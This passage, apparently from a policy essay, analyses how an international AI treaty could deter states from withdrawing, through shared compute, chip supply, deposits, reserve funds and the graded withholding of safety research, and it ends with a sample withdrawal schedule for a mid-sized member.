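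A real treaty would offer much less than this. Under a rule like EuroHPC's, each member gets back roughly what it put in. Its only gain in compute is the occasional chance to run one very large job on all the members' machines at once. A rule more generous to poorer members would make the treaty worse for the United States. Suppose the United States, China and the EU each contributed a tenth of their compute and split the pool equally. The United States would supply 83% of the pool and get a third of it. It would gain computing time by leaving, so its yearly benefit *b* in the stay condition would be negative, counting only compute.

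### A joint laboratory next to American spending

The "CERN for AI" budget of €30–35 billion over three years also appears in an earlier proposal, *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues). At $1.15 to the euro, the upper figure is about $13 billion a year. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the combined 2026 investment plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX at as much as $828 billion, or about $2.3 billion a day. At that rate, the five companies would spend the laboratory's annual budget in about six days. The $828 billion is the top of the range and includes some investment outside AI, but a lower figure would make little difference. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total without SpaceX at $720–740 billion.

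The comparison is similar for hardware. Reddel and Pataki's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* suggests buying about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips. Each contains two AI chips, and Epoch AI's data count each chip as roughly 2.5 H100s, so the laboratory would have the equivalent of about a million H100s. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) gives figures that imply a world total of about 44 million H100 equivalents in July 2026. On that basis, the laboratory would add about 3% to American capacity. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a smaller world total of 17.1 million, which would raise the addition to 8%. A single American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, would have more capacity than the laboratory, with about 1.4 million H100 equivalents planned according to Epoch AI's data.

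The laboratory would also have to keep growing to stay useful. If American capacity grows 2.5-fold every year, a pool of fixed size that starts at 3% of it will fall to 1.2% after one year and 0.5% after two.

To estimate what a state would lose if excluded, suppose the treaty gave it computing time worth the laboratory's entire $13 billion a year and charged no dues. The other members could cut off all of this computing time, so the recoverable share *r* is 1. The discount factor is 0.9, as in the earlier examples. The replacement time *T* is one year for the United States, where companies build data centres quickly. It is three years for China, which would struggle to get the chips, and four for a middle power that has to find chips, a site and electricity.

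| | Own yearly AI investment | Replacement time *T* | Loss from exclusion | Loss compared with a year's investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $828 billion | 1 year | $13 billion | 1.6% |
| China | About $100 billion | 3 years | $35 billion | 35% |
| Middle power | $10 billion | 4 years | $45 billion | 450% |

The Chinese investment figure is for 2025 and comes from Abecassis and colleagues, while the middle power's is an assumption. The estimated losses are almost certainly too high for all three, because no treaty would give one state the whole laboratory for free. A middle power could also rent some computing time commercially.

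But the table leaves out the savings from sharing training costs, which matter a good deal to smaller states. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model. If ten states split the cost of a $6.6 billion training run equally, each pays $660 million and gets the whole model. A state that left would have to pay ten times as much for the next model or go without. The United States would also save money by sharing, but its companies already train several such models themselves.

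### What a state could gain by leaving

The gain from leaving, *G*, is much harder to estimate than the loss, because it depends on what a government thinks it could do with AI without the treaty's limits. Three rough cases give an idea of the range.

In the mildest case, leaving lets American companies use their new data centres four months sooner than the treaty would have allowed. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) estimates that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million, or over 5% of its total value. If 5% also holds for the $828 billion the five companies are investing, a year's delay would cost them about $41 billion and four months about $14 billion. This counts only the owners' returns, and a real treaty would restrict training more than it would delay the opening of data centres.

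The second case is a lasting commercial lead. Suppose leaving brought a country's companies an extra $50 billion in profit every year for ten years. For scale, Microsoft alone earned nearly $134 billion in its latest financial year. The lead would be worth $326 billion, discounted at the same rate as before.

The third is a decisive military advantage. Nobody can put a sensible price on it, but a government might well value it as highly as ten years of American defence spending, at roughly $1 trillion a year. That comes to about $6.5 trillion.

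| Gain from leaving | Yearly benefit needed to hold the United States | China | Middle power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few months' advantage, $14 billion | $14 billion | $5 billion | $4 billion |
| A lasting commercial lead, $326 billion | $326 billion | $120 billion | $95 billion |
| A decisive military advantage, $6.5 trillion | $6.5 trillion | $2.4 trillion | $1.9 trillion |

A joint laboratory costing $13 billion a year could therefore almost keep the United States in the treaty when leaving would gain it a few months' advantage, if the United States got all of the laboratory's benefit. The benefit would have to be 25 times larger to outweigh a lasting commercial lead. No plausible research benefit would come close to outweighing a decisive military advantage for any of the three states.

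The table assumes that every state is equally tempted to leave, which overstates the temptation for the middle power. A country with 2% of the world's compute is very unlikely to gain a decisive lead by leaving, whatever the treaty had prohibited. If the most it could hope for is a few months' use of a better model, a fairly modest benefit would keep it in the treaty.

The third case matters even to a government that isn't confident of winning. A 5% chance of an advantage worth $6.5 trillion is worth $326 billion, as much as the commercial lead. But leaving could also restart a race that a rival might win. If the United States thought leaving would give it a 5% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over China, and China a 5% chance of gaining one over it, the expected gain and loss would roughly cancel out. Fear of losing the race would then do far more to keep the United States in the treaty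 than access to any laboratory could. Finke reaches a similar view by assuming that members can't halt each other's AI development. The great powers would then be "bound by only minor material factors", and would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

How a government weighs these costs and benefits depends on how powerful it expects AI to become. Forethought says American leaders might think AI will be about as important as electricity or the internet, or they might take seriously the prospect of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself so quickly that algorithms could become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. Forethought thinks the first view is more likely, and says that sharing costs would matter more in that case. Under the second, the United States would accept much larger costs because it would expect much larger gains. This is a problem for a treaty that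 relies on research benefits, because those benefits would matter least when leaving was most dangerous.

### What partners could still offer the United States

A joint project provides more than compute, and a supporter could reasonably object that the calculation so far covers only the benefit the United States needs least.

Partners could share the cost. The eight other founders in Forethought's plan would pay in proportion to their combined 15% stake. If the project cost $100 billion a year, they would pay about $15 billion, a little more than a CERN for AI would cost. Later investors would also pay a share, but some of them might be American companies. Sharing the cost would save the US government money only if it would otherwise have paid for the project itself, and private companies currently pay for most American AI development.

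That private money could run short, though. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that four of the five companies had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning they spent more on investments than their operations brought in. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about this spending. If investors became less willing to fund it, foreign governments' money would become more valuable.

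Forethought also suggests that an international project could pay for training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The United States could probably do much of this alone. According to Epoch AI, the leading laboratories don't use most of the world's AI compute, and Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025. The American government could therefore try to triple the size of a run by gathering these companies' machines into one project, though the companies would object. All the foreign compute in the world would add only 39% to what the country already has.

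The stronger argument for a larger project is financial. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue, and even the United States might then want partners. A 15% contribution would be worth $150 billion. To raise that, the eight other founders would have to find more than ten times the annual budget of a CERN for AI, and they have shown little sign of wanting to spend that much. The United States rejoined ITER for a machine it had no plans to build alone, and nothing comparable exists in AI yet.

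Foreign talent is probably a smaller benefit than it first appears. Abecassis and colleagues find that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or currently work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count would include both a Canadian who has worked in California for 20 years and one who never left Toronto. The United States already has the first researcher and would keep him after leaving the treaty, unless Canada called him home and he agreed to go. The 100 were also chosen by Google Scholar citations, which don't show whether someone can run a frontier training project.

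Forethought lists a ban on citizens working for American AI projects among the threats that other countries could make. A ban would be very hard to enforce on people who already live in the United States, some of whom would presumably change citizenship, but it would be more effective against future recruits. Juijn and colleagues report that 71% of AI researchers who went to graduate school in Europe still work there and more than 13% leave for the United States, so a European ban would affect a noticeable but not enormous number of people. Voluntary departures might be more effective than a ban. Forethought thinks foreign researchers may grow nervous about helping to build AGI if the United States would end up wholly dominant, and they could take jobs elsewhere.

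Safety research could be the one area where the leader is behind. Reddel and Pataki argue that a public laboratory could quickly overtake the leading companies there, because the companies invest far more in capabilities than in safety. A finding that let American companies release their models four months earlier would be worth roughly the $14 billion in the mildest case above. But the threat to withhold such findings would be weak, because the remaining members would want the companies building the most dangerous models to have every new one, so *r* is probably close to zero for this benefit.

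Americans themselves might prevent an exit. University researchers often lack the compute that company laboratories have, so a shared cluster would be worth far more to them than to their country as a whole. They might campaign for it as Austrian physicists did for CERN, but they would have no coalition partner to block the exit. American presidents have left treaties, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, without a vote in Congress. The researchers would also face much richer opponents, because the companies that own most of the compute would gain from escaping the training limits unless they lost foreign customers by leaving. Forethought suggests that other countries could threaten to close their markets to American AI products, which would give the companies a reason to lobby for staying. Such a trade sanction would probably be more effective than a research benefit.

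### When the leading state holds the hostages

The calculations so far cover what the other members could take from the United States, but the United States could also take compute from them. If it left the three-way pool described earlier, where it supplied 83% of the compute, the others would be left with 17%. A threat to leave would therefore be a good way for the United States to win concessions, such as looser training limits or a larger share of the computing time.

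A pool built without the United States would still depend on it. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in a note that access to computing power means "in practice" access to American-produced chips. In January 2025 the American government announced a rule that would have sorted all countries into groups with different access to those chips. The rule also covered model weights, with broad exemptions, according to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before it took effect, but the next government could write another. The Fable order of June 2026 showed that the United States can also cut off hosted access to a model.

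The United States would be a strong enforcer against everyone else, because a middle power that left the treaty could hardly build a frontier model without American chips. A treaty could therefore hold middle powers very firmly while barely holding the United States. Middle powers might still join, since the United States can already cut them off and the treaty would at least give them some say in when it does.

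American chips may also be the best thing a treaty could offer China. Epoch AI estimates that people smuggled about 660,000 H100s' worth of chips into China up to the end of 2025, roughly a third of its total compute, which suggests how much Chinese companies want them. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Without foreign memory chips, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, so China would take a long time to replace American chips. A legal right to buy them would give China much more to lose than the $35 billion in the table. But China would keep the chips it had already bought, and the American government would have to trust China with far more compute than it has now. The United States is also less exposed if the two quarrel, since Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as vulnerable to disruptions in the supply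 of chips.

The United States is less vulnerable but not safe, because other states supply things it could not replace in a year. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The Netherlands supplies essential machines for making them. China also has some leverage. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, reports that China has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, and that more than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers come from China.

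New chips matter far more to the United States than a share of other countries' existing chips. If its compute would otherwise have grown to 2.5 times its size in a year, a year without new chips would leave it with 40% of the compute it had expected. Losing all foreign compute under the most generous pool would leave it with 72%.

The financial loss would also be large. Suppose American companies could buy no new AI chips for four years. The first year's purchases would be four years late, the second year's three years late, and so on. If each year's delay costs $41 billion, as before, the discounted total is about $375 billion. That is more than the commercial lead in the second case, but far less than a decisive military advantage. Four years might be optimistic, since Abecassis and colleagues estimate that bringing chipmaking back to the United States would cost more than $500 billion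 over 20 years.

Treaty members could, as a benefit of membership, guarantee each other chips and the equipment to make them. Forethought already lists a secure supply, with priority for the United States, among the reasons to join. But the United States has that supply now without a treaty, so the guarantee would be worth little to it unless other states were prepared to interrupt sales to a country outside the treaty. The threat would have little force without Taiwan, which is not among the founding members Forethought proposes.

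## Whether the remaining members would carry out the cut-off

Chipmakers that refused to sell to the United States would lose most of their market. The remaining members would lose less by excluding a smaller state, but they would still lose its dues, its scientists, the data it collects and any parts that only it makes. CERN could manage without Russia's contributions, while ITER kept Russia partly because it needed Russian components. A government thinking of leaving can also estimate these losses, and if they are large, it may expect the others to relent.

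The United States left the World Health Organization on 22 January 2026. CIDRAP's *WHO updates all 3 viral strains* reports that it had been providing more than $680 million a year and was one of the organisation's main scientific contributors. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* reports that it left without first settling its debts, as the WHO's rules require. The Infectious Diseases Society of America warned that the country would no longer take part in the WHO's flu monitoring network. A month later, however, American government scientists joined the WHO's meeting on the next flu vaccines by video. NPR's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026) quotes the American health department saying that they would share surveillance data and expertise. The WHO could have excluded them, but the remaining members would then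 have had less data for choosing their own vaccines.

### Why members may prefer a deal

The state in the earlier examples would lose $20.6 billion if the others cut it off. Suppose it would gain $15 billion by leaving. Its exit would do $10 billion of harm to the other members, and cutting it off would cost them another $4 billion in lost dues, staff, data and parts.

| Outcome | Departing state | Other members |
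|---|---|---|
| It stays | 0 | 0 |
| It leaves and they cut it off | −$5.6 billion | −$14 billion |
| It leaves and they go on sharing | +$15 billion | −$10 billion |

If the state believes the threat, it stays. But the members decide whether to cut it off only after it has left, when they have already lost the $10 billion. Cutting it off would cost them another $4 billion, so they keep sharing. The state foresees this and leaves, even though the threatened penalty is larger than its gain from leaving.

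The departing state and the remaining members would probably bargain over the price of continued access. A cut-off would cost them $24.6 billion in total, which they would save by reaching a deal. If they split that saving equally, the state would pay $8.3 billion and still gain $6.7 billion from leaving. To make leaving unprofitable, the members would have to charge at least $15 billion, which would give them about 77% of the saving.

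The remaining members have more reason to be firm if other states are watching. *The Accommodation Dilemma* (Walter 2021) examines the problem members face when voters in one country choose to leave an institution or renegotiate its terms. Generous terms may encourage others to leave, but harsh ones sacrifice useful cooperation. In the example, if a second departure would also do $10 billion of harm, the members should cut off the first state only if sparing it would raise the chance of a second departure by more than 40 percentage points. That is a large rise if only one member is wavering, but if five were, a rise of eight points for each would be enough.

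Voters in the remaining states also matter. Jurado, León and Walter (2022) argue in *Brexit Dilemmas* that people generally oppose concessions to a departing country on zero-sum issues, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but accept more of them on cooperative issues. Time on a shared cluster is close to zero-sum, so voters might readily support taking it back, but they would probably be less willing to end joint medical research.

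The members could instead threaten to abandon the treaty's limits on AI if anyone left. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, shows why a large group would rarely do this. Suppose each country that complies lowers its own payoff by 5 but raises every country's payoff, including its own, by 2. With three members, each gains 1 overall. If one leaves, the other two would each lose 1 by continuing to comply, so they would stop. With ten members, the nine left after a departure would still gain 13 each by complying, so nobody would believe a threat to stop. Withdrawing shared compute and research access from the state that left would harm the remaining members much less, which is a good reason for the treaty to provide those benefits.

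Such threats can work in large treaties. Barrett notes that the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries outside it, and nearly every country has joined. But in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, he warns that strong trade restrictions in a climate treaty might lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommends separate but linked agreements, each with its own means of enforcement. An AI treaty could similarly set separate exit rules for compute and safety research.

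### Making the threat harder to abandon

Hovi, Greaker and colleagues (2012) point out in *A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime* that the Kyoto Protocol's penalties were not legally binding and that countries could ignore them without further punishment. An AI treaty could have a state's benefits end automatically on a fixed date unless the other members vote to continue them.

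Whether cooperation continues or ends by default can decide the outcome. CERN's agreement with the institute at Dubna survived although 13 of CERN's 23 members voted to end it. If continuing the agreement had needed a two-thirds majority, it would have ended, because at most ten members could have voted to continue it.

Automatic loss of benefits suits withdrawal better than an alleged breach of the training limits, which needs a hearing first, because a letter of notice is unambiguous. The remaining members could still restore the benefits by amending the treaty or signing a new agreement with the state that left. But they would have to do so openly, and one determined member might be able to stop them.

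The departing state should have no vote on its own case. This would solve only part of the problem in Forethought's plan, under which the United States could block its own punishment. The eight other founders together hold just 15% of the shares and would still need the support of later investors, some of which might be American companies. Requiring the other members to agree unanimously would let one friendly government protect the departing state, so a two-thirds majority of them is probably better.

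A deposit would make the penalty easier to impose. Each state could pay money to an independent trustee when it joined, receive the interest while it stayed, and forfeit the money when its exit took effect. In the example, a deposit of slightly more than $15 billion would make leaving unprofitable even if the members later restored the state's access. The members would have little reason to return the deposit, because they would lose nothing by keeping it. Keeping a deposit would also be much easier than collecting an unpaid debt, such as the American debt to the WHO.

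If the members received the forfeited money, though, they might try to provoke an exit, so it should go to poorer countries that have no say. A deposit is also impractical for a leading state, because no government is likely to hand over $326 billion, the value of the lasting commercial lead considered earlier, as security for an AI treaty.

The remaining members would lose less from the cut-off if they prepared for it. They could keep a reserve fund large enough to replace a large contributor's dues for two years, store spare parts, keep copies of shared data and train a second person for each essential job. In Harstad, Lancia and Russo's (2015) model of climate agreements, strategic investments similarly reduce the need for a long, damaging punishment when countries can't monitor each other perfectly.

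The members should be able to spend the fund only after a cut-off. If they could use it for something else, spending it on a cut-off would still feel like a loss. With $3 billion reserved this way, the cut-off in the example would cost them only $1 billion more. They would then have reason to carry it out if relenting raised the chance of a second departure by more than 10 percentage points, instead of 40.

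### Whether to withhold safety research

Suppose shared safety research would halve the yearly chance of a serious AI accident in a departed state, from 2% to 1%, and that an accident would do $200 billion of damage there and $500 billion in the other members' countries. Withholding the research would then cost the departed state an average of $2 billion a year and the other members $5 billion. The other members would lose more than the state they were trying to punish, so that state would have good reason to expect them to give in.

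In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) compare AI safety to a stable climate. One country can enjoy either without leaving less for others, and it is hard to exclude anyone. They also expect too little investment in AI safety, since each country can benefit from work that others pay for. This is a reason to reserve research findings for members who contribute, although a treaty could instead require members to fund safety research and publish the results.

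Others argue for sharing between competitors. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe "areas of mutual interest" in which sharing does little competitive harm, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that if one state learns how to align AI (make it act as intended) and shares the method, other states are likely to adopt it. The United States set a Cold War precedent in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

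Some safety methods also make AI more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. This can make the model less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes it more useful. Blomquist and colleagues call the general problem "safety-capability entanglement". A state that left to build a more powerful model would want such methods. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) therefore suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation with China and instead discuss risk-management protocols or incident reporting.

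*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses four risks of cooperation in each of four areas of research. Cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give a rival the chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

They judge two of the areas easier to share. Verification research develops ways to check claims about AI, such as how much compute a training run used. This research need not improve anyone's models, though inspectors might learn too much about a data centre's security. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what all sides already know.

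Shared infrastructure is a harder case, because a cluster built for safety experiments can also train dangerous models. Evaluations, the tests of what a model can do, are also a harder case. Evaluators look for ways to get a model's best performance, and a rival can use the same methods. For example, telling models to "think step by step" was useful in testing and improved their performance on many tasks. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also give a developer a target to train towards.

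Bengio and colleagues nevertheless include some risk evaluations among the areas of mutual interest. This conflicts only partly with Bucknall and colleagues, who see little danger in sharing tests for false or biased answers. Both works rely on expert judgement rather than experiments, and they aren't fully independent, since Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann contributed to both. Bucknall and colleagues discuss rivals in general, but a state that has just left a treaty to escape its training limits deserves more suspicion than a typical rival.

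The remaining members should keep sharing with a departed state any incident warnings, protocols, verification methods and safety findings that do little to raise capability, and withhold the rest. An independent panel should sort the research as it is produced, because members who waited until a state had left would be tempted to call everything dangerous. The members should ask the departed state for incident reports in return, but keep sending warnings even if it refuses, because a threat to stop them would be unconvincing.

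This duty to share should be in the treaty, because a common interest in safety may not be enough to sustain sharing. China and the United States opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago. Rivalry has since derailed their official cooperation on nuclear security, although the American non-profit NTI helped to hold talks between experts at the centre in July 2026 (NTI, 2026). RAND argues that such contacts can make later cooperation possible, which is another reason to maintain them after a member leaves.

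### How fast to cut and how easily to forgive

An immediate cut-off gives the departing state no time to stockpile models or finish a forbidden project on the shared cluster. But it also harms hospitals and researchers who had no part in the decision, and the other members take all their losses at once. A gradual cut-off is easier to carry out and gives the departing government time to change its mind.

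A government that expects harsh penalties on the day it gives notice may also choose to stay in the treaty and secretly break its limits instead. A state that gives notice should therefore immediately lose only the benefits that would help it build dangerous AI or that nobody could recover later.

Letting a state return early could also weaken the deterrent. In the example, a state that expects to be back after two years loses only $11.4 billion, so it would leave for a gain of $15 billion. A fee for returning could restore the deterrent by covering the $3.6 billion difference. If the state has already made its whole gain by then, the fee must be at least $4.4 billion, because money due in two years is worth only 81% as much as money today. The state would still be better off paying any fee below $11.4 billion than staying out for two more years, which would cost it $11.4 billion at that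 point.

But the government that pays the fee to rejoin may not be the one that left. President Trump began withdrawing from the WHO in his first term, and President Biden reversed the decision on his first day in office. A leader who expects a successor to pay the fee has little reason to care about it, and the successor may stay out to avoid it. The members might also waive the fee to get a large contributor back. CERN went further when Spain returned, giving it a discount.

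It would probably be better to let a state that left return in stages. The members could restore ordinary research access quickly, and the most sensitive benefits only after inspecting what the state had built outside the treaty, much as the EU readmitted Switzerland to its research programmes in stages. This would weaken deterrence somewhat, but a state with no realistic way back has a strong reason to build permanent substitutes or join a rival group.

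### A schedule for one departing state

Suppose a mid-sized country with no large data centres gives six months' notice on 1 January. It has a share of the joint cluster, hosted access to a frontier model, 40 scientists in the joint laboratory and a deposit with the trustee. It also holds the weights of an older model.

| Benefit | When it stops | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, chips and sensitive training methods | On notice | The members could not reliably get them back |
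| Large training runs on the cluster | On notice | The country could take the finished model home |
| Votes on its own exit and access to confidential plans | On notice | It now has different interests from the other members |
| Ordinary computing time | Falls by a sixth each month from 1 February and ends on exit | Researchers can move their work, and the government feels the loss while it can still reconsider |
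| Hosted access to the frontier model | On exit, with a limit on bulk use from the day of notice | Hospitals and ministries need time to switch, but the country shouldn't collect answers to train its own model |
| Laboratory posts | On exit, with an extra year for doctoral students to finish | Other staff need time to hand over their work |
| The deposit | On exit | The country can still save it by cancelling its notice |
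| Incident warnings, protocols, verification methods and open safety findings | Never | An accident there could hurt everyone |
| Security fixes for the older model | Never, if they don't make it more capable | The country will go on using the model anyway |
| The older model's weights | Never | The members can't know whether it has deleted every copy |

The treaty would have to specify everything that stops before 1 July, when the country's withdrawal takes effect. The reserve fund would replace the country's dues from that date.

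If the country cancels its notice at the end of April, it will have lost one month's worth of its ordinary computing time. It should get its full share back from May, but the other members should keep the hours it has lost. Otherwise a government could give notice every January just to see what the others would offer it to stay.
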